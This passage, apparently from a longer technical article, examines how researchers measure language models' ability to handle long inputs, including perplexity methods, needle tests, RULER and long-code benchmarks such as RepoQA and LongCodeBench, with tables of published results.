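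With two symbols and C = 15, P is zero for strings shorter than 15 symbols, so no number of these strings gives a guarantee. P is 1/32,768 at 15 symbols and 0.57 at 30, so doubling the length reduces the number of strings needed by a factor of almost 19,000. Beyond 30 symbols, more length helps little because P cannot exceed 1. Cutting text into short training sequences saves computation, but by this calculation it can remove most of the examples that would teach a model to handle long inputs. The result applies to fixed-precision models without positional encoding, and the calculation assumes uniformly random strings, which are very different from source code.

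## How is length extrapolation measured?

Researchers measure length extrapolation by how well a model predicts long texts or performs tasks on them. Both approaches give a curve of scores against input length. The curve is easy to misread, since it can stay flat because the model ignores distant text, or fall for reasons unrelated to the training length.

### Perplexity

Measuring perplexity requires only long texts, not questions or answers, but the result depends on how the tester divides the text. Non-overlapping evaluation splits the text into chunks of the chosen input length and scores every token in each chunk. Sliding-window evaluation moves a window along the text by a fixed number of tokens, the stride, and scores only the new tokens at each step.

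If a text has eight tokens and the input length is four, non-overlapping evaluation needs two passes, and its predictions have 1, 2, 3, 4, 1, 2, 3 and 4 tokens of context, an average of 2.5. A sliding window with a stride of one needs five passes, and its predictions have 1, 2, 3, 4, 4, 4, 4 and 4 tokens of context, an average of 3.25.

Non-overlapping scores are therefore affected by what Press and colleagues call the "early token curse", which causes most of ALiBi's apparent improvement on longer inputs. For T5's bias, the two methods even show changes in opposite directions. When Press and colleagues roughly doubled the input length of a model trained at 512 tokens, its perplexity fell from 19.65 to 18.79 with non-overlapping chunks but rose from 17.92 to 18.51 with a sliding window. At 3,072 tokens, the sliding-window perplexity was 30.77.

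A sliding window with a stride of one is very slow because the model processes most tokens once for every position in the window. Chi and colleagues tested ALiBi with a method that needs less computation, since it scores only the last token of each of 1,000 segments. This method is also fairer than non-overlapping evaluation because only the amount of preceding text changes.

Even with a fair method, low perplexity on a long text is weak evidence that a model uses all of it. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Can Perplexity Reflect Large Language Model's Ability in Long Text Understanding?*, compared three models with long context windows on books, using inputs of 76,000 tokens. They also tested Llama 2, giving it only the previous 4,000 tokens for each prediction. In a separate retrieval test, the three long-context models had to find the name of one person's cat in a list of 3,200 people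 and their cats. (The paper gives the average surprise per token, converted to perplexity here.)

| Model | Context for each prediction | Perplexity | Retrieval accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| YaRN 7B | Up to 76,000 tokens | 6.54 | 6.5% |
| LongLoRA 7B | Up to 76,000 tokens | 7.40 | 48.5% |
| Yi 6B | Up to 76,000 tokens | 7.92 | 38.0% |
| Llama 2 7B | Up to 4,000 tokens | 6.92 | Not tested |

Llama 2 predicted the books better than two of the models that had up to 19 times as much context. The model with the best perplexity was by far the worst at retrieval. The comparison favours Llama 2 because it was evaluated with a sliding window, while the others were evaluated on chunks, where the first tokens have little context. This effect should be small, because only about 5% of the tokens in a 76,000-token chunk have fewer than 4,000 tokens before them.

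### Scoring only the tokens that need distant text

*What is Wrong with Perplexity for Long-context Language Modeling?* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) argues that the problem with perplexity is that it averages over all tokens. Most tokens are easy to predict from nearby text, and they outweigh the few that depend on text further back. The paper's measure, LongPPL, is the perplexity on only those "key tokens".

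A separate, strong model called the evaluator picks the key tokens. It predicts each token twice, once with the full context and once with only the last 4,096 tokens. A token counts as key if it meets both of these conditions:

log p(token | full context) − log p(token | last 4,096 tokens) > 2

log p(token | full context) > −2

The first condition requires the full context to make the token more than 7.4 times as likely. The second requires a probability above 13.5%, which excludes tokens that are hard to predict even with the full context. In a source file, the argument names in a call to a function defined far from the call would probably qualify, but the brackets and commas around them would not.

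In a collection of government reports, fewer than 10% of tokens met the first condition. Fang and colleagues calculated LongPPL for a range of models on 50 of these reports and compared it with the models' scores on three suites of long-input tasks. Lower perplexity should go with higher scores, so a perfect measure would have a correlation of −1. LongPPL had correlations of −0.96 with LongBench, −0.86 with LongEval and −0.84 with RULER. Ordinary perplexity had correlations of −0.11, 0.31 and 0.33 with the same suites.

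Bertsch and colleagues found a similar contrast in their 26 models. LongPPL, RULER and HELMET agreed closely with one another, but training loss during context extension explained only 6% of the variation in HELMET scores. Perplexity on academic texts and code before the extension explained at most 20%.

LongPPL needs an evaluator that is good at using long contexts, and it does not work if a model is its own evaluator. *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) found that the measure is often unstable on texts with fewer than ten key tokens. A strict threshold also excludes small gains. In *What Kinds of Tokens Benefit from Distant Text?* (2024), doubling the context made more than 40% of tokens at least slightly easier to predict in almost every setting.

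*Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) accepts that averaging is a problem but argues that perplexity also tends to favour less confident models, especially on long inputs. A model that is usually right but occasionally very confident in a wrong token can score worse than one that spreads its probability over more tokens. LongPPL is still a perplexity, so it presumably has the same bias. A diffusion language model's loss is only a bound on its negative log-likelihood, so tasks are usually more informative than perplexity for comparing the model with an autoregressive one.

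### Needle tests

Gregory Kamradt published the best-known needle test, "needle in a haystack", in 2023. The tester inserts a sentence, the needle, into a long, unrelated text and asks the model a question that only this sentence answers. The tester varies the length of the text and the depth of the needle, which is its position as a percentage of the text. The scores form a grid, with one cell for each combination of length and depth.

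Scores at each needle depth can show how a model fails. A model that can use only the last 4,096 tokens of a 16,384-token input will find every needle in the last quarter and none elsewhere, so its average score will be 25%. A model that finds one needle in four at every depth will have the same average, and only the scores by depth will distinguish the two.

When a test truncates prompts to fit a model's context window, the model can get a respectable score at a length it never processed. *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* (2026) describes a RULER evaluation that cut prompts this way, and notes that a model could still answer if the needle was in the part that remained.

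Needle tests are also easy in ways that real documents are not. *One Thousand and One Pairs* (2024) points out that the needle is unrelated to the text around it, which makes it easier to find. The question also usually repeats words from the needle, so the model can find the needle by matching them.

### RULER and effective length

Hsieh, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *RULER*, added harder tasks that a program can generate at any length. The suite has 13 tasks in four families:

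- Retrieval tasks hide one or more needles, sometimes with similar ones as distractors, and may require the model to return several of them.
- Variable tracking hides a chain of assignments such as X1 = 12345, X2 = X1 and X3 = X2, and the model has to list every variable with the value 12345.
- Aggregation tasks require the most common words in a long list, so the model has to take account of the whole input.
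- Question answering hides the paragraph with the answer among other paragraphs from the same dataset.

Hsieh and colleagues also defined a model's effective length as the longest input at which its average score is above 85.6%, the score of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 at 4K tokens. They tested 17 models with 500 examples per task at each length. The table shows five of the models.

| Model | Claimed window | Effective length | 4K | 32K | 64K | 128K |
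|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 128K | 64K | 96.5 | 94.8 | 88.4 | 66.6 |
| Qwen2 72B | 128K | 32K | 96.9 | 94.1 | 79.8 | 53.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 32K | 16K | 93.6 | 75.4 | 49.0 | 13.8 |
| DBRX | 32K | 8K | 95.1 | 63.1 | 2.4 | 0.0 |
| LWM 7B | 1M | Under 4K | 82.3 | 69.1 | 68.1 | 65.0 |

Effective length is useful for checking developers' claims, but it does not measure extrapolation. It depends on an arbitrary threshold, and LWM scores below that threshold at every length even though its score declines slowly as inputs get longer. It also does not account for training length. The curves for Llama 3.1 and Qwen2 have much the same shape, although Llama 3.1 was trained at 128K and Qwen2 was trained at 32K and relied on extrapolation methods beyond that.

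A sudden collapse is more informative. DBRX's score fell from 63.1% at the end of its claimed window to 2.4% at twice that length. Hsieh and colleagues saw a similar pattern in LWM models trained at different lengths, whose scores declined steadily up to the training length and dropped abruptly past it. But Mistral's score declined gradually beyond its window, so the lack of a sudden drop does not prove that a model extrapolates.

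RULER gives one score for each length and does not break scores down by depth. Hsieh and colleagues recommend it as a convenient check but say it should not replace more realistic tests.

### Tests without matching words, and tests of the whole input

Ali Modarressi and colleagues published the NoLiMa benchmark in 2025 to stop models from finding needles by matching words. *Tagging-Augmented Generation* (2025) gives an example in which the needle places Yuki's home next to the Semper Opera House, and the question is which character has been to Dresden. To answer, the model has to use the fact that the opera house is in Dresden.

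This makes the test much harder. In *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026), as the context grew from 4K to 32K tokens, the accuracy of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 fell from 86.4% to 77.0% on a question-answering task, but from 36.7% to 17.2% on NoLiMa. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model fell from 85.2% to 75.4% on question answering and from 30.6% to 4.0% on NoLiMa. The same model could therefore seem fairly robust or nearly useless at 32K, depending on the test.

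Jain and Velingker (2026), in *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench*, kept the length fixed at about 128K tokens and varied the task. The model had to search a list of about 26,000 random strings of letters for five consecutive strings in alphabetical order. In harder versions, it had to find the longest alphabetical run, or the list also contained eight near misses, each with one pair of strings swapped. The table gives accuracy for three models, all since replaced by newer ones, at their high reasoning setting.

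| Task | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find an ordered run of five | 97% | 62% | 43% |
| Find the longest ordered run | 23% | 12% | 2% |
| Find the run among scattered near misses | 1% | 0% | 2% |
| Find the run with near misses grouped around it | 98% | 70% | 64% |

The number of tokens is a poor guide to difficulty. GPT-5.4's accuracy fell from 92% to 10% when Jain and Velingker used shorter strings, fitting about 60,000 of them into the same 128K tokens.

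GPT-5.4 scored that 92% when it could write up to 128K tokens of reasoning and answer. The limit for the results in the table was 16K, and running out of tokens was the main cause of failure, so some of the low scores reflect the output limit as much as the ability to use a long input.

### Decline inside the window

Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, tested whether longer inputs make models worse at solving problems even when they can find all the relevant information. They took short problems in arithmetic, general knowledge and programming, split each into evidence and a question, and put filler between them. They also asked the models to recite the evidence and the question word for word. With 30,000 tokens of input, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 recited both perfectly for 970 of 1,000 problems from MMLU, a multiple-choice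 knowledge test, but its accuracy in solving the problems fell by 24.2%.

Replacing the filler essays with blank spaces reduced the damage but did not remove it. Du and colleagues then masked the filler so that the models could attend only to the evidence and the question.

| Task | Llama, no gap | Llama, 30,000 masked tokens | Mistral, no gap | Mistral, 30,000 masked tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
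| Adding three of 50 variables | 97.0% | 47.0% | 66.0% | 32.0% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 86.1% | 66.5% | 64.5% | 49.4% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 62.8% | 41.7% | 53.8% | 42.0% |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 57.3% | 7.3% | 34.8% | 26.9% |

Attention dilution can't explain these declines, because masked tokens receive no attention. Du and colleagues suggest that training biases models towards certain positions. This fits the idea from the first section that training may include too few distant pairs of tokens.

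The paper's claim about length "alone" goes a little too far. Both models use rotary encoding, which depends only on relative positions, so the masked test changed the distance between the evidence and the question. In another test, Du and colleagues put the blank spaces before the evidence and the question directly after it. Accuracy still fell by up to 20% for Llama and 17% for Mistral, but the models could attend to the spaces in this test. Each test therefore leaves a possible cause other than length.

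The retrieval check is also limited because the models recited the evidence in a separate prompt. A model that can recite the evidence when told to may still fail to retrieve it while solving the problem. When Mistral recited the evidence first and then solved the problem from the recitation alone, its GSM8K score at 26,250 tokens rose from 35.5% to 66.7%.

Larger models did better. With 30,000 blank spaces, GPT-4o still added the variables perfectly, and its GSM8K score fell only from 87.8% to 80.8%.

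Llama was trained at 128K and these inputs were about a quarter of that length, so its decline was not a failure to extrapolate. A tester therefore needs to know how fast a model declines within its training length before attributing a decline beyond it to a failure to extrapolate. If a model trained at 8K scores 92% at 4K and 88% at 8K, a score of 84% at 16K would continue the trend, while 40% would be good evidence of a failure to extrapolate.

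### Retention

Retention is a model's score at a long input length divided by its score at a short one. It allows comparisons between models that start from different levels, but it can flatter a weak model. Consider two invented models, both trained at 4K:

| Model | Score at 4K | Score at 16K | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 63% | 70% |
| B | 30% | 27% | 90% |

B has better retention, but A answers more than twice as many questions correctly at 16K. B's score was low to begin with, and the few questions it can answer may be easy at any length. If the test is multiple choice with four options, comparing retention is even more misleading, because guessing scores 25%. B's advantage over guessing falls from 5 points to 2, a retention of 40%, while A's falls from 65 to 38, a retention of 58%.

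In the RULER results, for example, LWM's score at 128K is 79% of its score at 4K, compared with 69% for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. Yet Llama scored higher at every length tested.

### A fair comparison

To find out which of two models extrapolates better, a tester should take these precautions:

- Test both models at the same multiples of their training lengths. An input of 16K tokens is four times the training length of a model trained at 4K, but only twice that of a model trained at 8K. Results at equal absolute lengths are useful as well, because dilution depends on the number of tokens.
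- Count the instructions, the question and the output as part of the length. A document of 4,096 tokens with 300 tokens of instructions and a 512-token answer comes to 4,908 tokens, which is 20% over a training length of 4,096. In a diffusion model such as LLaDA, the masked positions for the answer take up space from the first step.
- Use the same texts for both models, and count their length with each model's own tokenizer. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) describes a test that sets lengths in characters because tokenizers divide the same text differently. The filler should also be the same, since *UNREAL* (2026) found that passages resembling the question lowered NoLiMa scores more than random ones did.
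- Match the rotary base, the training data and the design of the attention layers. As Bertsch and colleagues' results showed, models with the same training data can still differ greatly on long inputs. If the models are existing ones that differ in several of these respects, a difference in scores can't show which one caused it.
- Include a short input, well within both training lengths, and one at the training length itself. These show how good each model is at the task and how fast it declines before extrapolation begins.
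- Report retention next to the absolute scores and the score for guessing.
- Report the results by depth, with enough questions at each one. For example, *HeadMem* (2026) describes a NoLiMa test with 58 questions at each of five depths. With 58 questions, a score of 50% has a margin of error of about 13 points, so only large differences between depths would be meaningful.

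## How is understanding of long code tested?

A long program puts different demands on a model than a long piece of prose. Readers can usually follow a sentence with a misspelt word, but a program with one wrong character in a variable's name may not run. Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can Vision-Language Models Handle Long-Context Code?* that a single missing operator can make code invalid. A line may also depend on a definition thousands of tokens away. In one of their examples, the model has to complete a line that creates a `SingleCellSelection` object, and only the class definition shows what the object needs. After a compression tool cut the definition to shorten the input, the model created a `SelectCellCommand` instead.

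Large programs also contain many functions that look alike. *LONGCODEU* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-4o, when asked to find functions related to a given one, often returned functions with a similar structure that did something different, or even the opposite. But code is so repetitive that a few nearby lines are often enough to predict the next one. After `total = 0`, a programmer who wants an average will very likely write `count = 0`. A test can therefore give a model a very long input that it can answer correctly using only the end.

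### Finding a function from its description

The simplest tests hide a function in long code and have the model repeat it. *Qwen2.5-Coder Technical Report* (2024) describes one called Needle in the Code, in which the developers inserted a very simple function at various positions in a repository and the model had to reproduce it at the end. Qwen2.5-Coder managed this on inputs of up to 128K tokens, but the task mainly tests copying.

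Liu, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *RepoQA*, chose needles that already belonged to the repository and gave the model a description instead of a name. They built the test in five steps:

1. They chose ten popular repositories in each of five languages (Python, C++, Java, TypeScript and Rust). They joined each repository's source files into one long file, ordered by their dependencies.
2. They cut this file into 64 equal chunks and took the first function in each chunk that had a unique name and a body under 2,000 bytes. From these they drew ten at random, which gave 500 needles in all.
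3. GPT-4 Turbo described each needle in four parts: purpose, input, output and procedure. Its instructions were to leave out the names of the function and its variables, so that a model could not find the needle by matching words, and to include details that set the function apart from others.
4. For each needle, they built a context of 16K tokens from the surrounding code. The ten needles from a repository sit at depths of 10%, 20% and so on up to 100%.
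5. They put a short instruction first in the prompt, then the code, then the description, and then the instruction again. The model has to output the whole function.

The order of the prompt matters when comparing causal and bidirectional models. If the code comes before the description, a causal model processes the code without access to the description, while a bidirectional model can use the description as it processes the code. This might help the bidirectional model at any length.

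To score an answer, a program takes the first valid block of code in it and compares it with every function in the context. The program uses BLEU, a measure from machine translation that scores two texts from 0 to 1 by how many short runs of tokens they share. The model passes if the needle function is the closest match, with a BLEU score above 0.8.

Consider an invented item with this description:

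- Purpose: finds the average duration of successful requests.
- Input: a list of request records.
- Output: a number, or zero if no request succeeded.
- Procedure: adds up the durations of the successful requests, counts them, and divides the sum by the count.

The needle is this function:

```python
def mean_latency(samples):
    total = 0
    count = 0
    for s in samples:
        if s.ok:
            total += s.ms
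            count += 1
    return total / count if count else 0
```

Suppose the repository also has a function `mean_size`, which differs from the needle only in its name and in summing `s.bytes` instead of `s.ms`. If each word and symbol counts as one token, a model that returns `mean_size` gets a BLEU score of 0.88 against the needle. That is above the threshold, so the model fails only because its answer matches `mean_size` even better. A model that finds the right function but renames `total` to `subtotal` throughout gets 0.79 and also fails. RepoQA therefore tests exact copying as well as search, and a low score does not show which of the two went wrong.

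Liu, Tian and colleagues tested 33 models, all of which are now old. Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o tied for first at 90.6%, and the 7-billion-parameter CodeGemma came last at 2.2%. They also ran a version that replaced the programmers' comments with numbered ones, so that the code's length and the needles' positions stayed the same.

| Model | Window | With comments | Without comments |
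|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 128K | 90.6% | 93.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 1M | 90.0% | 54.2% |
| Llama 3 70B | 8K | 82.2% | 86.2% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 128K | 76.4% | 92.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 8K | 53.6% | 56.2% |
| DeepSeek Coder 33B | 16K | 48.4% | 75.4% |

Most models did better without comments, even though comments should make a function easier to find. Gemini 1.5 Flash did much worse because it often kept counting the numbered comments instead of doing the task. Details unrelated to length can evidently change scores by 20 or 30 points.

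Code tests rarely use inputs longer than a model's window, but the test of the two Llama 3 models did. Their window is 8K tokens, so Liu, Tian and colleagues rescaled the rotary encoding to fit the longer input, without further training. The 70-billion-parameter model's score of 82.2% is therefore good evidence for context extension, but not for direct extrapolation. CodeGemma, which also has an 8K window, scored 2.2%, but without a score on shorter inputs, it is unclear whether length was the problem.

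### Completing the next line

*RepoBench* (Liu, Xu and McAuley, 2023) tests code completion in Python and Java. In its RepoBench-C task, the model writes the next line of a file. The prompt starts with snippets from other files that define the modules this file imports, followed by code from the file itself, including its import statements and at most 30 of the lines before the missing one. One set of prompts has up to 1,925 tokens and the other up to 7,685, to fit models with context windows of 2K and 8K tokens. The average Python prompt in the longer set has only 3,967 tokens.

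The missing line can be of three kinds:

- the first line in the file that uses something from another file (cross-file-first);
- a later line that does so (cross-file-random);
- a line that uses nothing from other files (in-file).

Exact match is the share of lines that the model gets completely right. Edit similarity gives partial credit, with a higher score when fewer characters would have to change. If the correct line is `return total / count if count else 0` and the model writes `1` instead of `0` at the end, exact match is zero but edit similarity is 97%, even though the program now returns the wrong value when `count` is 0. Edit similarity is therefore high for almost any plausible line. In the Python tests with shorter prompts, Codex (the OpenAI model behind the first version of GitHub Copilot) scored 72.2% on edit similarity but only 31.3% on exact match.

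On the shorter Python prompts, StarCoder, an open model with an 8K window, was level with Codex, with an exact match of 31.7%. On the longer prompts, StarCoder fell to 26.8%, while Codex rose slightly to 32.1%. The two sets of prompts contain different lines, but both models were tested on the same lines within each set, so the gap on the longer prompts is probably due to length.

A related task, RepoBench-P, shows how much a model can do with the current file alone. For this task, Liu, Xu and McAuley gave Codex either no code from other files, random snippets from other files, or the snippets most similar to the preceding lines. The table gives the exact-match scores.

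| Cross-file code | Python, all lines | Python, cross-file-first | Java, all lines | Java, cross-file-first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.2% | 26.8% | 40.4% | 30.7% |
| Random snippets | 34.2% | 28.1% | 40.8% | 31.3% |
| Most similar snippets | 37.1% | 32.1% | 41.8% | 32.7% |

Zhong and colleagues chose the cross-file-first setting for their own tests because they consider the current file insufficient there. Yet Codex kept 83% of its best Python score and 94% of its best Java score in that setting without any cross-file code. The comparison is imperfect because Codex could see more of the current file when it had no cross-file snippets, but it still shows a weakness in using this setting to measure extrapolation. The in-file code is at the end of the prompt, so a model that can use only the last few hundred tokens of a long input would lose little of its score.

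RepoBench is still in use. *Enhancing Repository-Level Code Completion with Reinforcement Learning in Real-World Scenarios* (2026) takes 32,000 examples from it. Researchers have also used RepoBench-C and RepoQA to compare diffusion models with autoregressive ones, as a later section describes.

### Tests that require more of the code

Newer tests use longer inputs and a wider range of tasks. *LongCodeU* (Li et al.) is designed to test understanding code separately from writing it. *LongCodeBench* (Rando, Kyuragi et al., 2025) uses questions (LongCodeQA) and bugs (LongSWE-Bench) collected from GitHub. *LoCoBench* (Qiu, Liu et al., 2025) uses whole software projects generated by language models. *LongBench v2* (Bai, Tu et al., 2024), a broader suite, includes 50 questions about code repositories.

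| Test | Code | Input length | What the model has to do | Scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongCodeU | 116 Python repositories | Up to 128K tokens | Eight tasks, such as listing functions, tracing variables and finding calls | Overlap with the correct code or text |
| LongCodeQA | 98 Python repositories | 32K to 1M tokens | Choose one of four answers to a question about the repository | Accuracy |
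| LongSWE-Bench | 61 Python repositories | 32K to 1M tokens | Fix a real bug | All unit tests must pass |
| LoCoBench | 1,000 generated projects in ten languages | 10K to 1M tokens | Eight tasks, such as refactoring, adding features and security analysis | 17 metrics combined |
| LongBench v2 (code) | Repositories supplied by the question writers | Median 167,000 words | Choose one of four answers | Accuracy |

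Li and colleagues conclude that performance "drops dramatically" once the code is longer than 32K tokens. This was not true of every task. GPT-4o's scores were as follows:

| Task | Up to 8K | 8K–16K | 16K–32K | 32K–64K | 64K–128K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| List all functions | 85.4 | 68.2 | 61.6 | 48.6 | 31.4 |
| Find where a variable changes | 92.0 | 90.2 | 88.0 | 85.6 | 87.1 |
| Find a function from its description | 80.5 | 86.4 | 87.7 | 90.7 | 81.8 |
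| Find the functions that a given one calls | 65.4 | 74.0 | 75.6 | 67.3 | 74.6 |

GPT-4o was as good at 128K as at 8K at finding a function from its description, a task close to RepoQA's. It got steadily worse at listing functions, but this task gets harder with length because a longer program has more functions to list. Finding similar functions also gets harder, because the correct answers are the five functions that a separate model rates as closest to the given one, and a larger program has more near misses. GPT-4o's score on this task fell from 72.5 to 34.4.

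The averages in LongCodeU can also be misleading, because Li and colleagues tested each model only up to its maximum window. At listing functions, DeepSeek-Coder-V2 (128K window) scored higher than CodeLlama (16K window) in both length groups that both models completed. DeepSeek-Coder-V2's average was lower, at 38.7 compared with 68.6, only because it also included the longer, harder inputs.

The questions in LongCodeBench come from discussions of closed GitHub issues. Rando and colleagues found that general coding knowledge was enough to answer 64% of the questions in an early draft. They removed every question that GPT-4 could answer without seeing the repository, and only about 4% of the original issues became questions. For LongSWE-Bench, they combined the files that the real fix changed with random files from the same repository until the prompt reached the required length.

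| Model and task | 32K | 64K | 128K | 256K | 512K | 1M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, questions | 72.6% | 73.7% | 78.3% | 72.3% | 78.7% | 80.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, questions | 75.2% | 71.1% | 71.7% | 67.7% | 68.1% | 69.8% |
| Qwen2.5 14B, questions | 61.9% | 65.8% | 68.5% | 63.1% | 70.2% | 40.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, bugs | 29% | 19% | 15% | 3% | – | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, bugs | 23% | 25% | 22% | 24% | 12% | 7% |
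| GPT-4.1, bugs | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% | 2% |

Each length uses different repositories, so scores may fall at greater lengths only because the questions are harder. Each length also has only 47 to 113 questions, so most of the changes in the first two rows could be chance. Qwen's fall to 40.0% at a million tokens is too large to be chance, and GPT-4.1's 80.0% on the same questions suggests that they were not unusually hard. Similarly, Claude 3.5 Sonnet dropped from 15% to 3% on bugs between 128K and 256K, while Gemini 2.5 Pro held steady.

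GPT-4.1 answered up to 80% of the questions but fixed almost no bugs, whereas its predecessor GPT-4o fixed 11% at 32K. Rando and colleagues suggest that newer models have become more specialised. Alternatively, GPT-4.1 may often have got the required patch format wrong, since any small error counts as complete failure. Whatever the cause, a score near 1% at every length can't be used to measure the effect of length, because it has no room to fall.

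LoCoBench is much larger, with 8,000 tasks, but is less useful for measuring the effect of length. Qiu and colleagues tied difficulty to length, so that the "easy" tasks have 10K to 100K tokens and the "expert" ones 500K to a million. A drop in scores from one level to the next could therefore be due to difficulty or length. It is also unclear how a quarter of the tasks can be at the expert level, as they are supposed to be, when the average project has 14,559 lines, or about 150K tokens at roughly ten tokens per line. Only 10% of the final score comes from metrics of how well a model uses and remembers long inputs. The rest measures qualities such as robustness, security and "solution elegance". Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best overall score, while Gemini 2.5 Flash was best at using long inputs.

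The code questions in LongBench v2 are hard for people too. Experts who could search the files answered 44% of them correctly within 15 minutes, and guessing scores 25%. GPT-4o scored 56% with the repository and 34% without it. The 9-billion-parameter GLM-4 model scored 28% with the repository and 34% without it, so the code did not raise its score. Bai and colleagues cut out the middle of any input that exceeded a model's window. The open models they tested had windows of 128,000 tokens and the median repository had 167,000 words, so most repositories lost part of their code, possibly including the part with the answer.

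The suite has only 50 code questions, so each is worth two points. *A.X K2 Technical Report* gives results for the full suite and for a filtered version that drops 40% of the code questions, leaving 30.

### Removing the answer options

Multiple choice makes scoring simple, but a model may recognise the right answer without being able to work it out from the code. In *Robustness and Reasoning Fidelity of Large Language Models*, Maharaj, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested this on LongCodeQA and on new questions about Java and COBOL, an old language still common in banking and government. They shuffled the answer options, removed them, or inserted extra code. When there were no options, another language model judged the answers.

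| Code | Model | Length | With options | Without options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 32K | 80.5% | 42.5% |
| Python | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 128K | 79.3% | 46.7% |
| Python | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 32K | 77.0% | 53.1% |
| Python | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 512K | 76.6% | 44.7% |
| COBOL (Medicare prices) | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 32K | 98.4% | 62.3% |
| COBOL (Medicare prices) | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 512K | 94.0% | 32.0% |
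| Java | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32K | 84.2% | 71.9% |
| Java | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1M | 80.7% | 69.3% |

Guessing explains little of the difference between scores with and without answer options. If Claude knew the answer to 74% of the Python questions at 32K and guessed the rest, we would expect it to score 80.5% with options and 74% without them. Maharaj and colleagues conclude that models rely on matching the options to the code. That is probably part of the reason, but some questions may also be too vague to have a single correct answer without the options, and the judging model may mark good answers wrong because they differ from the expected one.

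Answer options can also hide the effect of length. On the Medicare code, Gemini 2.5 Pro lost only 4 points between 32K and 512K with options, but 30 points without them. The decline without options was not gradual, since the model scored 71.4% at 256K. The questions on this test also differ between lengths. The Java test isolates the effect of length better because it uses the same 114 questions at every length, and there Gemini 2.5 Flash hardly declined even at a million tokens. However, the questions are about Elasticsearch, Kafka and two other well-known projects, so the model may have answered partly from memory.

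The results do not support the abstract's further claim that shuffling the options substantially lowers scores. GPT-4o scored 2 to 4 points lower than in Rando and colleagues' original results, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 405B scored higher at every length tested. Rando and colleagues had already placed the correct answer at random, so there was little reason to expect a large effect.

Maharaj and colleagues found that accuracy depended more on the position of the relevant code than on the position of irrelevant code. They inserted the code needed for the answer at the start, middle or end of the input. On COBOL questions at 64K without answer options, Granite 4, a model with 8 billion parameters, answered 16% correctly when the code was at the start, 36% when it was in the middle and 62% when it was at the end. At 128K, Llama 3.1 405B scored 40%, 47% and 60% for the same positions.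 On Java questions at 128K, Llama scored 54%, 50% and 49% when irrelevant code was at the start, middle and end.

### Which tests are saturated?

A test is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer show which is better. Needle in the Code became saturated in 2024. RepoQA at 16K was nearly saturated that year, with four models scoring 90% or more, but it still separates small models well. In the 2026 study, the Medicare questions were saturated only when models were given answer options.

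Scores on LongCodeQA seem to have levelled off below the maximum. The highest score in Rando and colleagues' tests was 80.0%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 80.5% in the later study. Some of the remaining questions may be ambiguous or have wrong answers, in which case a better model would not score much higher. The low scores on LongSWE-Bench and LongCodeU come from models from 2024 and early 2025, so they are poor evidence of what current models can do.

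### Turning a code test into a test of extrapolation

Except for a few models with short windows in RepoQA, these tests measure how well models use windows that their developers say they support. Li and colleagues stopped at each model's maximum window, and Rando and colleagues left the table cells for longer inputs blank. Bai and colleagues shortened inputs that did not fit, as did Qiu and colleagues. Even Claude 3.5 Sonnet's steep decline on the bug tasks occurred within its window.

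A test of extrapolation must give the model complete inputs longer than its training length, with the precautions from the previous section. For code, the best way to lengthen a test item is to keep the question and the relevant functions fixed and add other files from the same repository. LongSWE-Bench pads its prompts this way, but it uses different repositories and bugs at each length, so its scores across lengths reflect both the padding and differences between bugs.

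RepoQA is easier to adapt because a program can build a context of any length around the same 500 needles. For a model trained at 4,096 tokens, a tester could use contexts of 2K, 8K and 16K tokens. With 50 needles at each depth, the scores by depth would show whether the model was using only the end of the context.

A completion test such as RepoBench-C needs an additional control, because nearby code helps so much in predicting the next line. The tester can run each item twice, once with the whole prompt and once with only its last part. If a model scores the same both times on prompts beyond its training length, it handled the longer input but gained nothing from it.

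## How far do code models extrapolate, and what has helped?

Code Llama, a family of models that Meta released in 2023, is an early and well-known example of a code model that seemed to extrapolate. Rozière, Gehring and colleagues (*Code Llama*, 2023) trained Llama 2 on at least 500 billion more tokens, mostly code, in sequences of 4,096 tokens. They then raised the rotary base from 10,000 to 1,000,000 to slow the rotations, and fine-tuned the models on sequences of 16,384 tokens. They tested the models on inputs of up to about 100,000 tokens, roughly six times the fine-tuning length.

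The models extrapolated very well as measured by perplexity. On source files of at least 50 kilobytes, perplexity kept falling far past 16,384 tokens for every model size and rose only slightly after 100,000. This fits the limit of about 129,000 tokens that Liu and colleagues' formula gives for this base.

Retrieval was less reliable. Rozière and colleagues joined Python programs into long prompts and inserted a function that returns a two-digit number. The model had to complete a line with that number. The table shows accuracy with the function at the start of the prompt, 20% of the way in and 40% of the way in. Each cell is based on 64 prompts.

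| Model | 16,000 tokens: start | 20% | 40% | 24,000 tokens: start | 20% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 54.7% | 100.0% | 98.4% | 3.1% | 85.9% | 85.9% |
| 13B | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 89.1% | 6.3% |
| 34B | 95.3% | 96.9% | 100.0% | 81.3% | 0.0% | 81.3% |

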